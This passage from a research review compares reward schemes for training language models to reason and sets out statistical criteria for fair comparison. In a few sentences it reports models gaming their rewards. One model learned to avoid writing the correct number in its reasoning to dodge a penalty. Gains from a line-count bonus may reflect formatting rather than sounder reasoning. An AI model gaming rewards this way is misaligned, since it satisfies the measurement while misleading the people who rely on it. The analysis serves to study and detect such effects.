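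Part of the gain may be real. Writing one calculation per line can help a model avoid slips, and the fixed rewards still favor correct answers. The three-line cap also limits the harm, because the bonus no longer affects the update once every attempt in a group has three lines.

Another part of the 21-point gain may come from formatting, because the test counts an answer outside the required tags as wrong. When Ahmadi and colleagues combined the top three functions, the model scored 58.5% under this strict rule and 67.7% under a lenient one, in which a program accepted a number from anywhere in the response. The best combination of five functions scored 66.0% under the strict rule and 67.3% under the lenient one, so its lead under the strict rule came entirely from putting more answers inside the tags. The team gives no lenient score for the model trained on the fixed rewards alone, so the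 share of the gain that comes from formatting is unknown.

The team ranked the functions by F1 to balance correctness against format. With their definitions, however, F1 depends only on accuracy:

F1 = 2 × accuracy ÷ (1 + accuracy)

Ranking by F1 therefore gives the same order as ranking by accuracy, and a model can move up the ranking just by fixing its format. Choosing the best of 50 functions on the test problems also inflates the chosen function's score, though probably by far less than 21 points.

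To check for padding, Ahmadi and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions. Right ones averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and a larger share of the lines in right solutions contained arithmetic. This makes blank padding unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the arithmetic is valid or whether training improved it. The reward ignored the content of the steps, yet it produced a larger accuracy gain than almost any other reported in this field. An accuracy gain shows that more answers passed the test's rules, but nobody can tell whether the reasoning became sounder without reading the steps.

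Other reward functions in the search greatly reduced accuracy. One gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and accuracy fell to 3.0%. Another penalized the model whenever the correct answer appeared in its reasoning. The model learned to avoid writing the right number while it worked, and accuracy fell to 5.5%.

### Comparing the main results

The next table gives one result for each main method. The baseline is a final-answer reward except where noted. Changes are in percentage points, except for search, where they are in F1 points.

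| Study | Training signal | Model size | Baseline | Change | Soundness of reasoning measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Numerical sub-goals | 7 billion | Final answer | +6.2, geometry | Yes, mainly against the untrained model |
| Wang and colleagues | Tests passed, weighted by difficulty | 8 billion | All tests passed | +1.3, code | No |
| Huang and colleagues | New evidence found by each query | 4 billion | Final answer | +3.1, search | No |
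| Fu and colleagues | Points matched in a reference solution | 4 billion | Final answer | +1.8, held-out mathematics | No |
| Yue and colleagues | Change in success rate | 1.5 billion | Final answer and format | +0.2, mathematics | No, only needless steps |
| Ai and colleagues | Change in success rate, with a length charge | 4 billion | Final answer | +3.1, mathematics | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Lowest PRM score, with some answer checks | 7 billion | Final answer | +5.0, mathematics | No |
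| Liu and colleagues | Good prefix | 8 billion | Final answer | +1.4, mathematics | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consistency, without correct answers | 7 billion | Final answer | +0.3, mixed tests | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Answer consistent with reasoning | 7 billion | Final answer | +2.2, video | Only whether the reasoning fits the answer |
| Liang and colleagues | Unusual correct attempts | 4 billion | Final answer | +10.1, AIME 2025 | No |
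| Agrawal and colleagues | PRM scores in all-wrong groups | 1.5 billion | Final answer | +3.0, mathematics | Only with a second PRM |
| Ding and colleagues | Penalty for flawed positives | 32 billion | Final answer | +3.8, mixed tests | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | PRM used to filter attempts | 7 billion | Final answer | +1.8, mathematics | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Rubric scores for each step | 8 billion | Final answer (DAPO) | +5.3, mathematics | Yes, but not against this baseline |

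The rows can't be ranked against each other, because their models, tests and baselines differ. The choice of baseline can affect the reported gain more than the method does. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO averaged 58.5% and DAPO averaged 67.3%, although both reward final answers, so their method's gain is 14.0 points over GRPO but 5.3 over DAPO.

The measured gain can also depend on model size. The sub-goal reward's lead in geometry falls from 6.2 points on the larger model to 2.0 points on Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model. Final-answer training lowered the larger model's score on only one test, and it did not lower the smaller model's score on that test, so a poor baseline run may explain much of the 6.2-point lead.

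Gains on training problems also don't reliably predict gains on held-out problems. Point matching beat the final-answer reward by 5.5 points on the competition problems used for training, but by only 1.8 points on held-out ones. On the held-out problems, pass@8 was 80.7% with point matching and 80.6% with the final-answer reward.

Only Ding's and Ye's teams directly compared how sound the reasoning behind correct answers was with that of a model trained on final answers. For most of the other methods, reasoning may have become sounder, stayed the same or got worse as accuracy rose.

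### Converting percentages into problems solved

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved accuracy by an average of about 20% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% on the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of the relative gain on each test, which is the improvement divided by the baseline's score.

| Test | GRPO | VeriGate | Change in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
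| AIME 2024 | 6.67% | 10.00% | +3.3 | 50% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 45.78% | +3.6 | 9% |
| GSM8K | 92.33% | 92.33% | 0 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 61.67% | 62.33% | +0.7 | 1% |
| Minerva | 18.38% | 20.22% | +1.8 | 10% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.67% | 31.00% | +0.3 | 1% |
| Average | 42.0% | 43.6% | +1.6 | 12% |

The AIME has 30 problems, so the rise from 6.67% to 10.00% means that VeriGate solved three problems and GRPO solved two. That one extra problem accounts for about 70% of the reported average relative gain, which would have been about 3.5% if the two methods had tied on the AIME.

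On the smaller model, VeriGate raised the average by 3.0 points, from 24.8% to 27.8%. About 70% of that gain came from AMC. VeriGate and the 24.8% baseline both scored zero on the AIME, which the paper counts as a gain of 0%, though the relative gain would have been undefined if VeriGate had solved any problems. The stronger baseline, Dr. GRPO, averaged 26.6%, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

The standard error indicates how far a test score could move by chance. For one attempt at each of n problems and a true accuracy of p, it is

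standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 10% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a gain of 3.3 points on such a test could easily be due to chance. On 500 problems, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Many studies reduce this noise by averaging several attempts per problem. Liu and colleagues used 16, and Xie and colleagues used 32 on the smaller contests. How much this helps depends on where the noise comes from. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 30 problems, averaging 16 attempts reduces the standard error of its score from 5.5 percentage points to 1.4. If it always solves the same three problems and never solves the rest, every attempt gives the same score, so averaging doesn't help, and its score on next year's contest could still be very different.

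### Do longer and harder problems gain more?

Across these studies, partial credit tends to help more on long or very hard problems. On GSM-Infinite, point matching by segment did slightly worse than a final-answer reward on the shortest problems but much better on the two longer sets. Zhao and colleagues' turn scores helped most on the editing tasks with the most turns.

VPPO's lead over GRPO was also larger on harder tests. On the four AIME and HMMT contests, it averaged between 2.1 and 2.6 points for each of the three models. On the other four tests, which are easier, it averaged 0.6, 0.1 and 1.6 points for the same models.

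The most detailed evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared step-by-step rubric scores with a single rubric score for the whole attempt. Across six tests, step-by-step scoring helped the 8-billion-parameter model more when solutions had more steps (r = 0.91). They also sorted the OlympiadBench problems into fifths by the length of the untrained model's responses. The gain was 0.7 points on the fifth with the shortest responses and 13.4 on the fifth with the longest. Some of that difference may come from the whole-attempt version getting stuck in loops, since its responses to the last fifth averaged 5,933 tokens, against 3,645 for the step-by-step version.

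Several results don't fit:

- On Xie and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, the gain was 6.6 points on Minerva, which had the shortest solutions, and less than one point on either AIME.
- In code, the same method's largest gain over whole-attempt scoring was 1.5 points on MBPP+, a set of short exercises. It still trailed DAPO there by 0.7 points.
- Point matching trailed the final-answer reward by 2.5 points on the 2025 AIME.
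- VeriGate gained almost nothing on OlympiadBench with either model.

The Minerva result may be noise. The model answered each problem only once, and the smaller model's Minerva score ranged from 58.5% to 66.5% depending on the rubric judge. The change on the 2025 AIME amounts to less than one problem, but the other results show that difficulty alone doesn't predict a gain.

Measuring gains in percentage points also exaggerates the pattern of larger gains on harder tests, because easy tests leave less room to improve. The 8-billion-parameter model's 1.8-point gain on MATH-500 removed 24% of the remaining errors, while its 5.8-point gain on the 2025 AIME removed only 10%. The results on GSM-Infinite are better evidence, because the same program generated problems of every length, and the model trained with the final-answer reward still had plenty of room to improve on the shortest ones.

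Length and difficulty probably matter because they make right answers rare, but even then the failed attempts must contain some useful work to reward.

### What a fair trial needs

A fair trial should give both methods the same total compute, including what the judge or PRM uses. In a comparison with VPPO, for example, the final-answer run should get about 10% more steps or attempts to offset VPPO's scoring time. Xie and colleagues' judge reads every attempt and needs more compute as the number of rubric items grows. The trial should also report one-off work, such as having GPT-5 prepare rubrics for 16,560 problems. Both methods need equal tuning and the same normalization, because changes to normalization alone account for part of several reported gains.

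Each method also needs several training runs. With a standard deviation of s between runs and k runs per method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2 ÷ k)

If the standard deviation across runs, s, is 1.7 points, as in Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment, a 2-point gain is twice its standard error with six runs per method. A 1-point gain would need about 23 runs per method to reach the same ratio. These numbers are rough because s was estimated from only three runs and will differ for other models. Researchers who can't do that many runs can still report the range of their results and avoid ranking methods that differ by a point.

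The test set should be large, and researchers should choose settings on separate problems. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because only the problems they disagree on affect the measured gap. If two similarly accurate models disagree on 15% of problems, a test of 1,500 problems measures the gap between them with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

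Results should include both single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) and pass@k, since a model can improve the first while losing rarer approaches that would have solved other problems. Liu and colleagues estimate pass@k by sampling n = 256 attempts per problem and counting the number correct, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of eight attempts are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − C(6, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 1 − 15 ÷ 70, or 79%. The evaluation stops at k = 128, half of its 256 attempts, to keep the estimate from becoming too noisy.

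To test soundness, people should mark the first error in each of a random sample of solutions with correct final answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote which. An automated judge that played no part in training can cover more solutions. The sample has to be larger than those used so far. If 25% of one model's solutions and 15% of the other's were flawed, it would take about 130 solutions from each model to make the gap twice its standard error. Ding and colleagues' readers checked 60.

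A trial could also include a third group of runs that use the final-answer reward plus a reward for layout alone, such as Ahmadi and colleagues' line count. If partial credit beats the final-answer reward but does no better than adding the layout reward, the gain probably doesn't come from recognizing correct steps.
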